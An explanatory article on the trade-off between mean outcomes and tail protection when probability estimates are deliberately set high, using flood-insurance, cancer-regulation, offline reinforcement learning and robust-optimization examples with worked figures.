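# Mean outcome versus tail reliability: the cost and value of cautious probability estimates in high-risk decisions

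## What is a cautious probability estimate, and what does it protect?

A cautious probability estimate is an estimate of the chance of harm that is deliberately set high. Health agencies use such estimates for chemicals that may cause cancer, and similar estimates appear in flood planning, engineering and finance. The usual defence is that missing a real danger does more harm than preparing for one that never comes. But a high estimate can lead a regulator to ban a useful product, or a firm to pay year after year for protection it hardly needs, and average results may suffer. The size of that loss, and the protection gained in return, depend on what "cautious" means and how one measures protection.

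The natural comparison is with the best estimate, which is the mean of the decision-maker's probability distribution for the unknown risk, with no lean in either direction. The Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, a 1986 critique of US cancer regulation, work through a small case. Scientists put the cancer risk from a chemical at 1 in 100,000 under one set of assumptions and at 1 in 10,000 under another. They think there is a 90% chance that the lower figure is right and a 10% chance that the higher one is. The best estimate weights each figure by its probability:

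0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (10 in 100,000) = 1.9 in 100,000.

The most likely value is 1 in 100,000, and the upper bound is 1 in 10,000. In regulatory writing, "best estimate" sometimes means the most likely value, but here it means the average, which is 1.9 in 100,000. More than half of that (1.0 of the 1.9) comes from the assumptions that the scientists think are probably wrong, so the best estimate already takes account of the bad possibility in proportion to its probability. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, most agencies of the time would have used the upper bound, which is a little over five times the best estimate. A cautious estimate like this gives the bad possibility more weight than its probability warrants.

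### Measuring results: the mean and the tail

We need a way to score decisions as well as risks to see what caution might protect. Suppose a hypothetical firm has a warehouse near a river. It can bear its own flood losses or pay $2,000 a year for a policy that covers any damage above $20,000.

| | Probability | Loss without the policy | Loss with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry year | 90% | 0 | 2 |
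| Minor flood | 6% | 10 | 12 |
| Serious flood | 3% | 20 | 22 |
| Extreme flood | 1% | 100 | 22 |
| **Mean** | | **2.2** | **3.4** |
| **Value-at-risk, 95%** | | **10** | **12** |
| **CVaR, 95%** | | **34** | **20** |
| **Worst case** | | **100** | **22** |

The mean outcome is the probability-weighted average. Without the policy it is 0.06 × 10 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.2. With the policy it is 3.4, because the firm pays 2 every year for cover that returns 0.8 on average.

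Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the losses. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount that the firm's losses have at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. For a loss X and a confidence level α, VaR is the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ α. Without the policy, the firm loses nothing in 90% of years and at most 10 in 96% of them, so the 95% VaR is 10.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the term, and gave 90%, 95% and 99% as the levels in common use. CVaR can never be lower than VaR at the same level, since it averages losses at least as large. In a short table of scenarios the calculation has a wrinkle. The extreme and serious floods together fill only 4 of the 5 percentage points, so the last point has to come out of the 6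 that belong to minor floods:

(0.01 × 100 + 0.03 × 20 + 0.01 × 10) ÷ 0.05 = 34.

Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, call this splitting a probability atom. They point out that many people mistakenly average only the losses above VaR, which would give 40 here. Their general formula is a weighted average, λ × VaR + (1 − λ) × (mean of the losses above VaR), where λ = (P(X ≤ VaR) − α) ÷ (1 − α). For the firm without the policy, λ is 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.2, so the formula again gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34.

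The worst case needs no arithmetic: it is the largest loss in the column, whatever its probability.

A firm that goes by the mean or VaR will decline the policy, and one that goes by CVaR or the worst case will buy it. VaR leads to the same choice as the mean because it does not depend on how bad the losses beyond it are. If the extreme flood cost 1,000 instead of 100, the uninsured firm's mean loss would rise to 11.2 and its CVaR to 214, while its VaR would stay at 10. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of a trader who sells options that pay out only after a huge market move. The trader collects a small premium nearly every time but occasionally faces ruin, a danger that VaR may not reflect at all. They also see an advantage in leaving out extreme losses when nobody has good estimates of them, because the resulting measure is steadier than one that averages them in.

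Many rules in engineering and finance are chance constraints, which require the probability of a bad outcome to stay below a stated level. Sarykalin and colleagues show that a chance constraint is equivalent to a VaR limit. For example, "the chance of losing more than 10 must not exceed 5%" means the same as "the 95% VaR must not exceed 10". The uninsured firm meets this limit because its chance of losing more than 10 is 4%, but the insured firm does not, because it loses 12 or 22 in one year out of ten. The rule sounds protective, but it would forbid the insurance policy that removes the catastrophic loss.

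Tail reliability is how well a decision rule performs in its worst cases. Claims about it need to state the measure and level used, because the policy in the example greatly improves CVaR and the worst-case outcome but slightly worsens the 95% VaR.

### Bad luck and wrong odds

Every figure in the table takes the listed probabilities as correct. A 1% flood is then plain bad luck, and economists reserve the word "risk" for chance of this sort, within a known distribution. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution is the right one. Suppose the hydrologists have erred and the extreme flood has a 3% chance, with dry years down to 88%. The mean loss without the policy rises from 2.2 to 4.2, and with the policy only from 3.4 to 3.8, so the policy now wins on average too. (The switch comes at 2.5%, where the expected payout just equals the premium.)

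The tail measures also change. At a 3% chance of an extreme flood, the uninsured firm's CVaR is 68, twice the figure in the table. Limiting CVaR therefore guards against bad luck under the listed odds, but those odds may be wrong. Sarykalin and colleagues advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) describes the standard way to handle wrong odds. It starts with a nominal model, the single distribution one would use with no allowance for error, and surrounds it with an uncertainty set of other distributions that might be true. The worst-case expected cost of a decision is its highest mean cost under any distribution in the set, and the ambiguity cost is the gap between that and its mean cost under the nominal model. If the firm admits any extreme-flood probability from 0.5% to 3%,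 with dry years making up the difference, the worst-case expected cost is 4.2 without the policy and 3.8 with it. The ambiguity costs are 2.0 and 0.4. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) means choosing the decision with the best worst-case expected result, so here it selects the policy. The worst case in DRO is the least favorable distribution in the set, and the firm still averages over wet and dry years under that distribution.

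The cancer example shows how much the two kinds of tail can differ. Suppose a million people come into contact with the chemical and each person's chance of cancer is independent of everyone else's. If the low risk is correct, about 10 of them will get cancer from it, though luck could plausibly make that 4 or 17. If the high risk is correct, about 100 will, give or take 20. The best estimate corresponds to 19 cases, which is unlikely under either assumption. If the low risk were correct, luck could not plausibly produce 100 cases, so a number that high would have to come from an error about the risk itself.

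A cautious probability estimate protects directly against this second danger. A regulator who adopts the figure of 1 in 10,000 is planning for the world in which the worrying assumptions are true, but still for the average of 100 cases in that world, not for an unlucky 120. The estimate protects against bad luck only indirectly, when the higher figure leads to a stricter decision that also cuts the worst losses. In the flood case, a firm that uses 3% instead of 1% buys the policy, and its largest possible loss falls from 100 to 22. If the firm knew for certain that the chance was 1%, it would have no ambiguity to guard against. A fear of losing 100 would then be a reason to look at CVaR or the worst case, but it would not be evidence that floods are more common.

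Health agencies make a related distinction between uncertainty and variability. The *IRIS Glossary*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency maintains for its database of chemical hazards, defines uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data can often reduce, and variability as real differences among people that more data can't remove. For example, an assessor may be quite sure that people drink different amounts of water but unsure how widely the amounts vary.

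### Three ways of making an estimate cautious

In its 2005 *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment*, EPA acknowledges that its estimates are "more likely to overstate than understate hazard and/or risk". There are three usual ways to produce this tendency to overstate, and an assessment may combine them.

One cautious method is to replace the central estimate of risk with an upper confidence limit. EPA analysts fit a curve to tumour data, usually from animals, and locate a dose near the bottom of the tested range. They generally take the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose and, by default, draw a straight line from there down to zero dose and zero risk. Using a lower dose for the same response makes the line steeper, so the estimated risk at any dose along it is higher. Suppose 10% of subjects develop tumours at a central estimate of 10 milligrams a day, and the lower limit is 5. At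 a thousandth of a milligram a day, the central estimate gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the lower limit gives 2 in 100,000. The slope of the line is the chemical's "slope factor", which EPA's *Basic Information about the Integrated Risk Information System*, last updated in October 2025, still defines as an upper bound approximating a 95% confidence limit on the added risk.

According to the National Research Council's *Review of EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Process* (2014), the 95% describes how often such an interval would contain the true value if researchers could repeat the data collection many times. It is not a 95% probability that this particular chemical's risk lies below the limit. A limit computed from one fitted curve also doesn't allow for the curve being wrong, and according to the EPA glossary, an "upper bound" is usually not a true confidence limit. How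 much using the limit raises the risk estimate depends on the data. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that under EPA's procedure in the 1980s, it usually doubled or tripled the estimate and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude.

Another way to make a cautious estimate is to use the most pessimistic model in a plausible set. Experimenters give animals very high doses, and several curves can fit the results but diverge at the low doses people encounter. Agencies in the 1980s typically relied on the "one-hit" model, under which even a single molecule can cause cancer and risk at low doses is proportional to dose. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that it often gave risk estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives, and that neither theory nor experiment could show which model was right. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, a group of decision analysts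 tried just two values for each of three disputed factors, and the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. An analyst who always takes the top of such a range is relying on the most alarming model, however improbable it is. More data of the same kind may not change the estimate, because it stays the same until someone rules that model out.

Dividing by multiplied safety factors is the crudest method and the easiest to apply. For harms other than cancer, EPA generally sets a reference dose, a daily intake that is likely to carry no appreciable risk over a lifetime. Its assessors start from a dose at or near the level that caused no observed harm in animals or people and divide it by a series of factors, generally of 10 each. The factors allow for sensitive people, differences between animals and humans, studies that were too short, studies that never found a harmless dose, and gaps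 in the data. An animal dose of 50 milligrams becomes 5 after one factor of 10 and 0.5 after two. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, describes the usual factors as 10 or 3 and the total reduction as 10-fold to 3,000-fold. The result is a dose rather than a probability, but lowering the dose that counts as safe has the same effect as overstating the harm at any given dose.

Cautious adjustments also multiply when an analyst makes them at several steps of one calculation. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a risk that is the product of five independent quantities. If assessors set each quantity at twice its expected value, the final figure is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell how much of it comes from caution. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA partly addresses this problem by asking assessors to report, as far as practicable, a central estimate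 along with lower and upper bounds.

### Where the caution sits

A decision-maker can put caution into the probabilities, the valuation of losses or the decision rule. The flood firm could use 3% in place of 1%, which raises its calculated mean loss without the policy to 4.2. It could keep the 1% but count a loss of 100 as if it were 300, because a loss of that size would close the business, and the calculated mean would again be 4.2. Or it could leave both the odds and the losses alone and adopt a cautious rule, such as refusing any option with a CVaR above 25. All three approaches lead it to buy the policy, and people have long disputed which is proper. They are also less distinct than they seem, because one can rewrite a cautious rule as a very pessimistic set of odds. For example, the uninsured firm's CVaR of 34 is exactly the mean loss it would expect if minor floods had a 20% chance,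 serious floods 60% and extreme floods 20%.

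## Does a cautious estimate always lower the average result?

A cautious estimate does not always lower the average result. Quite often it changes nothing, because the decision is the same either way. It can raise the average if the original estimate understates the danger or if the calculation leaves out part of the harm. If the best estimate is sound and the decision-maker has counted every loss in full, a cautious estimate can't raise the average.

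The flood firm, for example, buys its policy only if it puts the chance of an extreme flood above 2.5%. If the true chance is 1% and the firm doubles it to 2% to be safe, it still declines the policy, so its caution costs nothing. If it triples the chance to 3%, it buys the policy, and the price of caution (the mean outcome given up) is $1,200 a year.

### When the best estimate is sound

A forecaster is calibrated if harm follows 1% of the time after a forecast of 1%, 5% of the time after a forecast of 5%, and so on. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) restates the well-known result that no rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions has a higher expected value than acting as if the forecasts were correct. Among cases with the same forecast, the harm rate equals that forecast, so acting as if it were correct gives the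 best average result for that group. Since this holds for every group, no other rule can do better overall. Someone with extra information might do better, but only by making a better estimate, which could just as well be lower than the forecast as higher.

A small model shows how much caution can lower the average result. Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 and, if harm occurs, a loss of 100. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value is 1 − 100p, so the action is worth taking when p is below 1%. Suppose a decision-maker faces 10,000 such choices, with correct values of p spread evenly between 0 and 2%. The best-estimate rule approves the 5,000 actions with p below 1%. Their average risk is 0.5%, so about 25 end in harm, and the net value is 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500.

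A cautious decision-maker multiplies every p by some number k, at least 1, before comparing it with 1%. This approves only actions with p below 1%/k. The number of approvals falls to 5,000/k and their average risk to 0.5%/k, so the number of harms falls to 25/k². The net value is 5,000/k − 2,500/k², and dividing by the original 2,500 gives the share of value kept:

2/k − 1/k².

| Multiplier k | Actions approved | Expected harms | Net value | Value kept | Harms remaining |
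|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 25 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 6.25 | 1,875 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.25 | 475 | 19% | 1% |

The net value already subtracts 100 for each harm, so treating the last column as a separate benefit would count the prevented harms twice. Doubling p prevents 18.75 harms, worth 1,875, but gives up 2,500 in gains, which lowers the net value by 625.

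The same reasoning works for any gain G and loss L. The break-even probability is t = G/L, and a multiplier of k flips the decision from yes to no when p lies between t/k and t. Therefore:

price of caution per case = (share of cases flipped) × (average of G − Lp among the flipped cases).

With k = 2, the decision changes in a quarter of the cases. Their average risk is 0.75%, so each would have added 0.25 on average. Forgoing them lowers the average result by 0.0625 per case, or 625 over 10,000 cases.

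How much caution lowers the average result therefore depends heavily on how risky the actions are. If every action had a risk below 0.1%, a decision-maker could exaggerate the risks tenfold without lowering the average. If every action had a risk of exactly 0.6%, multiplying by 1.5 would also make no difference, but doubling would block every action and lose all their value. Small departures from the best estimate tend to lower the average only slightly, because actions just under the break-even point offer little net gain.

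### When the chosen option looks better than it is

All of this assumes that the forecasts are right on average at each level. Choosing the option with the highest estimate can break that assumption, even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, imagine three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, and picks the highest. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

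The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. In corrected figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) report an average disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in the first case and 92% in the second.

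A disappointing result doesn't mean the decision was bad. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the curse is an inflated estimate of value, and that the choice itself may still be good. If three estimates are equally noisy, subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change which is highest.

Taking uncertain estimates at face value does lead to worse choices when a reliable alternative is available. If the example includes a fourth option known for certain to be worth 0.5, an analyst who takes the other estimates at face value rejects it two times in three and gets 0.17 on average. An analyst who first subtracts 1 from each uncertain estimate chooses the sure option 81% of the time and gets 0.41 on average, more than twice as much.

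The same applies to harm estimates. Suppose every action in a batch has a true risk of 1.2%, and an unbiased safety test gives either 0.6% or 1.8% with equal probability. A decision-maker using the 1% threshold above would approve half of the actions and lose an average of 0.2 on each, for an overall average of −0.1 per case. Doubling the test results would raise the lower estimate to 1.2%, which is above the threshold, so every action would be blocked and the average would rise to zero.

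This doesn't contradict the result for calibrated forecasts, because a best estimate includes what one knew before the test, and a raw test reading leaves that out. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior distribution by Bayes' rule and ranking the options by the results. For example, suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 with an error of 1 then shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 5 with an error of 3 shrinks to 0.5, so the option with the lower original estimate ranks higher. This method corrects estimates most where the evidence is weakest. A blanket safety factor applies the same correction to every estimate, so it will usually correct some too much and others too little.

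Kiyani and colleagues study decision calibration, a condition that can be used to check whether forecasts need correcting. It is weaker than full calibration, requiring forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases for which they recommend the same action. The researchers prove that if forecasts meet this condition, a decision-maker who wants the best worst-case mean, and knows nothing else about the forecasts, should treat them as correct. The safety test above fails the condition because it reports a risk of 0.6% for the actions it clears, when their true risk is 1.2%. For forecasts with weaker guarantees, the best worst-case rule can be more conservative. In experiments on two datasets, one such rule did better than treating the forecasts as correct when the data shifted in ways the guarantee allowed, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

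### Learning from a fixed record

The same problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try new actions while it trains. Suppose that in this record treatment A worked for 600 of 1,000 patients and treatment B for 3 of 4. B has the higher success rate, 75% against 60%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, while A's runs from about 57% to 63%. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals and picks A.

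*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why this can help. Write R(a) for the true average reward of option a, and R⁻(a) for its lower confidence bound. Let a* be the best option and â the one with the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, then R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a*), and so

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*).

A pessimistic learner falls short of the best option by at most the amount it underrates that option. A learner that picks the option with the highest estimate can be misled by a large error on any option, including one that only four patients tried. Pessimism therefore works if the record covers one good policy well, while the simpler method needs good coverage of every policy. This result limits how badly the pessimistic learner can do, but it doesn't show that pessimism has the best average over all the situations the learner might face.

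Pessimism became the standard approach in the field, but recent results make it harder to defend as a general rule. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a neutral learner that averages over many plausible models of its environment and adapts to what it sees after training. The paper starts with a toy problem involving two slot machines, where the training data cover only one machine, which pays 0.5 on average. A strongly pessimistic learner never tries the other machine. The neutral learner tries it briefly, which loses a little if that machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

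The team then compared the neutral learner with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The neutral learner was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. Its average score trailed that of the strongest comparable pessimistic method in all four groups of tasks, narrowly in one (80.1 against 83.6) and badly in another (28.8 against 64.9).

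Adding a penalty for uncertainty to the same learner gives a cleaner comparison. On 12 walking and running datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80, while the largest cut it to 57. Some tasks improved a lot, one of them from 54 to 106, but each needed a different penalty. The researchers followed common practice and tuned their system using its results in the real test environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

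How pessimism is spread across the options may matter more than the total amount. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained networks to control a simulated robot arm mounted at four points around a circle, then tested them with the arm at other angles. Performance stayed close to the best possible when equivalent positions received equal pessimism, even with values understated by ten times the scale of the rewards. When the pessimism was unequal, increasing it made performance worse.

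Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) add in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that pessimism can make systems that keep learning after release forgo better results, because an action that training has all but ruled out may be hard to recover later, even if experience would have shown it to be good. Taken together, this work suggests that pessimism is most likely to raise the mean when the record is narrow and the learner will have little chance to correct itself.

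### Robust and optimistic decisions on new data

Researchers in operations research usually test robust methods by choosing a decision from one sample and scoring it on new data. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) did this for a shop that buys goods at 9, sells them at 10 and has 30 past observations of demand. Sample average approximation (SAA) treats the sample as the true distribution, so here it gives the nominal order. A robust shop plans for a nearby distribution that would lower its profit, and an optimistic shop plans for one that would raise it. Over 5,000 simulated samples, the nominal order earned 189 on average. No robust order did better, but an optimistic one earned 193. A shop that knew the distribution exactly could average only about 191, so both figures must carry some simulation error.

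Optimism can give a better average result because a decision based on a small sample varies from sample to sample, and this variation costs money whether the order is too high or too low. Leaning towards pessimism or optimism moves the decision away from its target, but it also changes how much the decision varies and how much that variation costs. When the lean is slight, the change in the cost of variation is larger than the cost of missing the target. If pessimism reduces the variation enough, the robust version has the better average result; otherwise the optimistic version may.

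Whether the estimate leans cautious or optimistic, the gain in the average result is usually small. With the best possible lean, the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the sample size, so doubling the data cuts it to about a quarter. Lam proves in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) that, as the sample grows without bound, no adjustment in a broad class, including robust and optimistic ones, improves on the nominal decision. It is also hard to know which way to lean. When Gotoh, Kim and Lim estimated the best lean by resampling the data, they got the direction right 88% of the time with 30 observations but only 49% of the time, about chance, with 15.

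Another drawback of the optimistic order is that it raises worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected result worsens as one perturbs the nominal model in the most damaging direction. Robust decisions lower this sensitivity. When Gotoh and colleagues returned to the subject in 2026, they still expected robust methods to improve the mean only slightly, if at all. Their argument for these methods is based on the trade-off between mean and sensitivity, which they plot as a frontier.

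Comparing means also leaves out some of the risk of learning from an unrepresentative sample. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) describes a retailer who orders too little after a slow year and runs out of stock in an ordinary week. Expected loss, averaged over possible samples, fully accounts for such mismatches. But under CVaR they add tail risk that the average CVaR of the chosen orders leaves out. In the paper's numerical examples, this extra risk made up roughly 74% to 97% of the retailer's shortfall against someone who knew the true distribution.

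### Counting the same concern twice

A high estimate can also give the best average result when underestimating does more harm than overestimating. Suppose a hospital stocks an antidote, and each unused dose is a loss of 1 while each missing dose is a loss of 9. One more dose is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the hospital should stock up to the 90th percentile of demand. This is the standard solution to what economists call the newsvendor problem. In the shop example, an unsold item is a loss of 9 and a missed sale is a loss of 1, so the best order is the 10th percentile of demand.

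If demand for the antidote is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 90th percentile is about 126. Stocking 100 would cost 80 on average, and stocking 126 costs 35. If an analyst has already raised the demand forecast to 120 to be safe and the hospital still adds its usual margin, it stocks 146 and pays 46 on average. The hospital is then acting as if a missing dose cost nearly 90 times as much as a spare one.

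Statisticians have a smooth version of the same idea called LINEX (linear-exponential) loss. If u is the true value minus the estimate, the loss is

e^(au) − au − 1,

where a is a positive number that sets how lopsided the loss is. It grows exponentially when the estimate is too low and roughly in proportion to the error when it is too high. The estimate with the lowest mean loss is (1/a) × ln E[e^(aθ)], where θ is the unknown quantity. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ + aσ²/2. With a flood crest that has a mean of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5, and with a = 2, the best height to plan for is 3.25 metres. The extra 0.25 comes from the costs of error, and the best estimate of the crest is still 3.

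The threshold model has the same kind of asymmetry, with a break-even point of only 1% because the loss from a harm is 100 times the gain from the action. As with the flood firm, raising the probability leads to the same decision as raising the loss, so a decision-maker who doubles p acts as if each harm caused a loss of 200.

That would be right if the true loss per harm were 200 and the analyst had written down 100 by mistake. Using the best-estimate rule with the wrong loss, the analyst would approve 5,000 actions, which would cause 25 harms and have a true net value of zero. Doubling p would raise the net value to 1,250. But if the analyst has already corrected the loss to 200, doubling p as well has the same effect as setting the loss to 400, and the net value falls to about 940.

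## How is the price of caution measured?

Researchers in optimization usually measure the price of caution by making a plan more cautious in small steps and recording how much the result worsens at each step. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) introduced the best-known version of this method, and its title became the usual name for the loss.

### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

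Their method applies to linear programmes, in which a planner chooses quantities x₁, x₂ and so on to maximize a total such as profit, subject to limits such as the capacity of a ship. Each limit has the form

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b.

Suppose the planner is unsure of the coefficients and knows only that the true value of each one lies within some distance âⱼ of its nominal value aⱼ. The robust version of the limit adds a safety margin:

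a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b,

where β(x, Γ) is the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|. The number Γ (gamma) is a budget for errors. The plan is certain to respect the limit as long as no more than Γ coefficients go wrong. A budget of zero gives the nominal plan. A budget equal to the number of uncertain coefficients gives a plan that works even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once, which is the full protection that Soyster proposed in the early 1970s.

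The margin is awkward to compute directly because which errors are largest depends on the plan. Bertsimas and Sim replace it with the smallest value of Γz + p₁ + … + pₙ for which z + pⱼ ≥ âⱼ|xⱼ| for every j, with z and every pⱼ at least zero. This gives the same total because, at the minimum, z is the Γ-th largest error and each pⱼ is the amount, if any, by which error j exceeds z. The robust problem is then another linear programme, only somewhat bigger than the original.

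If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the probability that the plan breaks a limit with n uncertain coefficients is at most

e^(−Γ²/2n).

Bertsimas and Sim also prove a tighter bound, which is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel. To keep the probability below 1%, a planner needs a budget of about 24 for 100 uncertain coefficients, 34 for 200 and 105 for 2,000. With only 5 coefficients, the planner needs full protection.

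They tested the method on a cargo problem. A hold has a capacity of 4,000, and the planner chooses from 200 items with nominal weights of 20 to 29 and values of 16 to 77. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its nominal weight.

| Budget Γ | Upper bound on chance of overload | Value loaded | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5,592 | 0 |
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 18% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
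| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

Giving up 1.54% of the value reduces the chance of overload to below 0.6%. Eliminating the remaining risk increases the loss to 5.5%. Under full protection, the nominal weight of the load can't exceed 4,000 ÷ 1.1, or about 3,636, so at least 364 units of capacity go unused if the nominal weights are right. With a budget of 36.8, the margin is at most 36.8 × 2.9, or about 107 units.

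Partial protection does not always reduce the loss much. Bertsimas and Sim also tested PILOT4, a problem from a standard library, in which no limit has more than 29 uncertain coefficients. With errors of up to 2%, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1%. Accepting a 2.3% chance of breaking a limit reduced that loss only to 6.9%.

The probability bounds also fail if the errors share a cause, such as a faulty scale. If every item were 10% heavier than measured, the load chosen with a budget of 36.8 would exceed the ship's capacity by about 7%. Bertsimas and Sim address this by applying the budget to the separate causes of error instead of the individual coefficients. But the planner still has to decide how large the errors might be. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that how to build budgeted uncertainty sets from data in a principled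 way is still largely unknown after more than 20 years.

### When lost value is not a lost mean

The 1.54% in the cargo example is a loss of cargo value, not of mean outcome, because the table leaves out what happens when the ship is too heavy. The unprotected load roughly fills the hold, so with symmetric errors it is too heavy about half the time. The load with a budget of 36.8 gives up 86 in value and avoids nearly all of these overloads. If each overload costs more than about 174, or 3% of the cargo's value, the protected load has the better mean outcome. The unprotected load is then the wrong baseline for a price of caution, because it is not the plan with the best mean outcome.

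According to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015), researchers usually report the price of caution as the ratio of the robust plan's value to the nominal plan's value, which is a rather pessimistic view because it considers only the costs of robustness. Theoretical ratios can be even more pessimistic. For cargo problems with weight errors of up to 10%, a formula quoted in the same survey gives a ratio of one half. This is an extreme case, like a hold with room for exactly two equal crates, where only one can be loaded if either might be slightly overweight. A ship with 200 small items to choose from loses far less.

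The price of caution also depends on what people can change later. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) studies a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers must fix the column's size before they know its load or the exact mixture, but operators can adjust the heating later. On a normalized scale, designs that ignored uncertainty had operating costs of 0.90 to 1.00 under nominal conditions. Worst-case costs were 1.25 to 1.46 for robust designs without later adjustment and 0.95 to 1.05 for those with it.

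Schwientek and colleagues define the price of caution as the performance lost if conditions turn out to be nominal. For the more expensive columns this price was zero, because operators could adjust them to reach the best nominal operating cost. Operators couldn't fully do this with cheaper columns, and the cheapest column that worked in every scenario cost about 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal one.

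Some of the measured price of caution may be unnecessary. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) points out that most solution methods consider only the worst case, so they may return a plan when another does equally well in the worst case and better in other cases. In its facility location experiments, avoiding such plans significantly improved results outside the worst case.

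### Worst-case sensitivity

Bertsimas and Sim's approach protects a plan against a set of possible coefficients, whereas distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects it against a set of probability distributions. Gotoh and colleagues show that for a small set of size ε,

worst-case expected cost ≈ expected cost under the nominal model + g(ε) × S.

Here S is the worst-case sensitivity of the decision, and g(ε) is the set's size, expressed as either ε or its square root. Minimizing the worst-case cost is therefore nearly the same as minimizing the mean cost plus a penalty for sensitivity. Increasing ε increases the penalty, and the resulting decisions nearly trace the frontier, the curve along which reducing sensitivity further would worsen the mean cost.

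The formula for S depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. One common choice is a version of the chi-squared distance. If the nominal probabilities are pᵢ and the alternative ones are qᵢ, the distance is

½ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1)².

Write qᵢ = pᵢ(1 + δᵢ), so that δᵢ is the proportional change in each probability. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the changes average zero under the nominal model. If the distance is at most ε, their variance is at most 2ε. The changes raise the mean cost by Σ pᵢδᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is the cost of outcome i, and this sum is the covariance between the changes and the costs. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the increase is at most √(2ε) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost. The most damaging distribution reaches this limit by raising each probability in proportion to how far the cost of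 that outcome lies above the mean. Therefore

worst-case expected cost = mean + √ε × √2σ,

and the sensitivity is √2σ. The formula is exact until the set is so large that some probability would have to become negative, after which it overstates the worst case.

For the flood firm, the losses have a standard deviation of 10.6 without the insurance policy and 4.5 with it, which gives sensitivities of 15.0 and 6.3. The worst-case expected costs are 2.2 + 15.0√ε without the policy and 3.4 + 6.3√ε with it. They are equal when ε is about 0.019. At that value, the worst-case distribution for the uninsured firm raises the chance of an extreme flood from 1% to 2.8%. A firm that takes errors of this size seriously should buy the policy, and its price of caution is 1.2.

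Other uncertainty sets give other measures of sensitivity. A total variation set limits the total size of the changes in probability, so the most damaging change moves probability from the outcome with the smallest loss to the one with the largest. A mean-plus-CVaR set weights the mean by 1 − ε and CVaR by ε. A budgeted set caps each probability at 1 + ε times its nominal value, and is unrelated to Bertsimas and Sim's budget for errors.

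| Uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | √2 × standard deviation | 15.0 | 6.3 |
| Total variation | ½ × (highest cost − lowest cost) | 50 | 10 |
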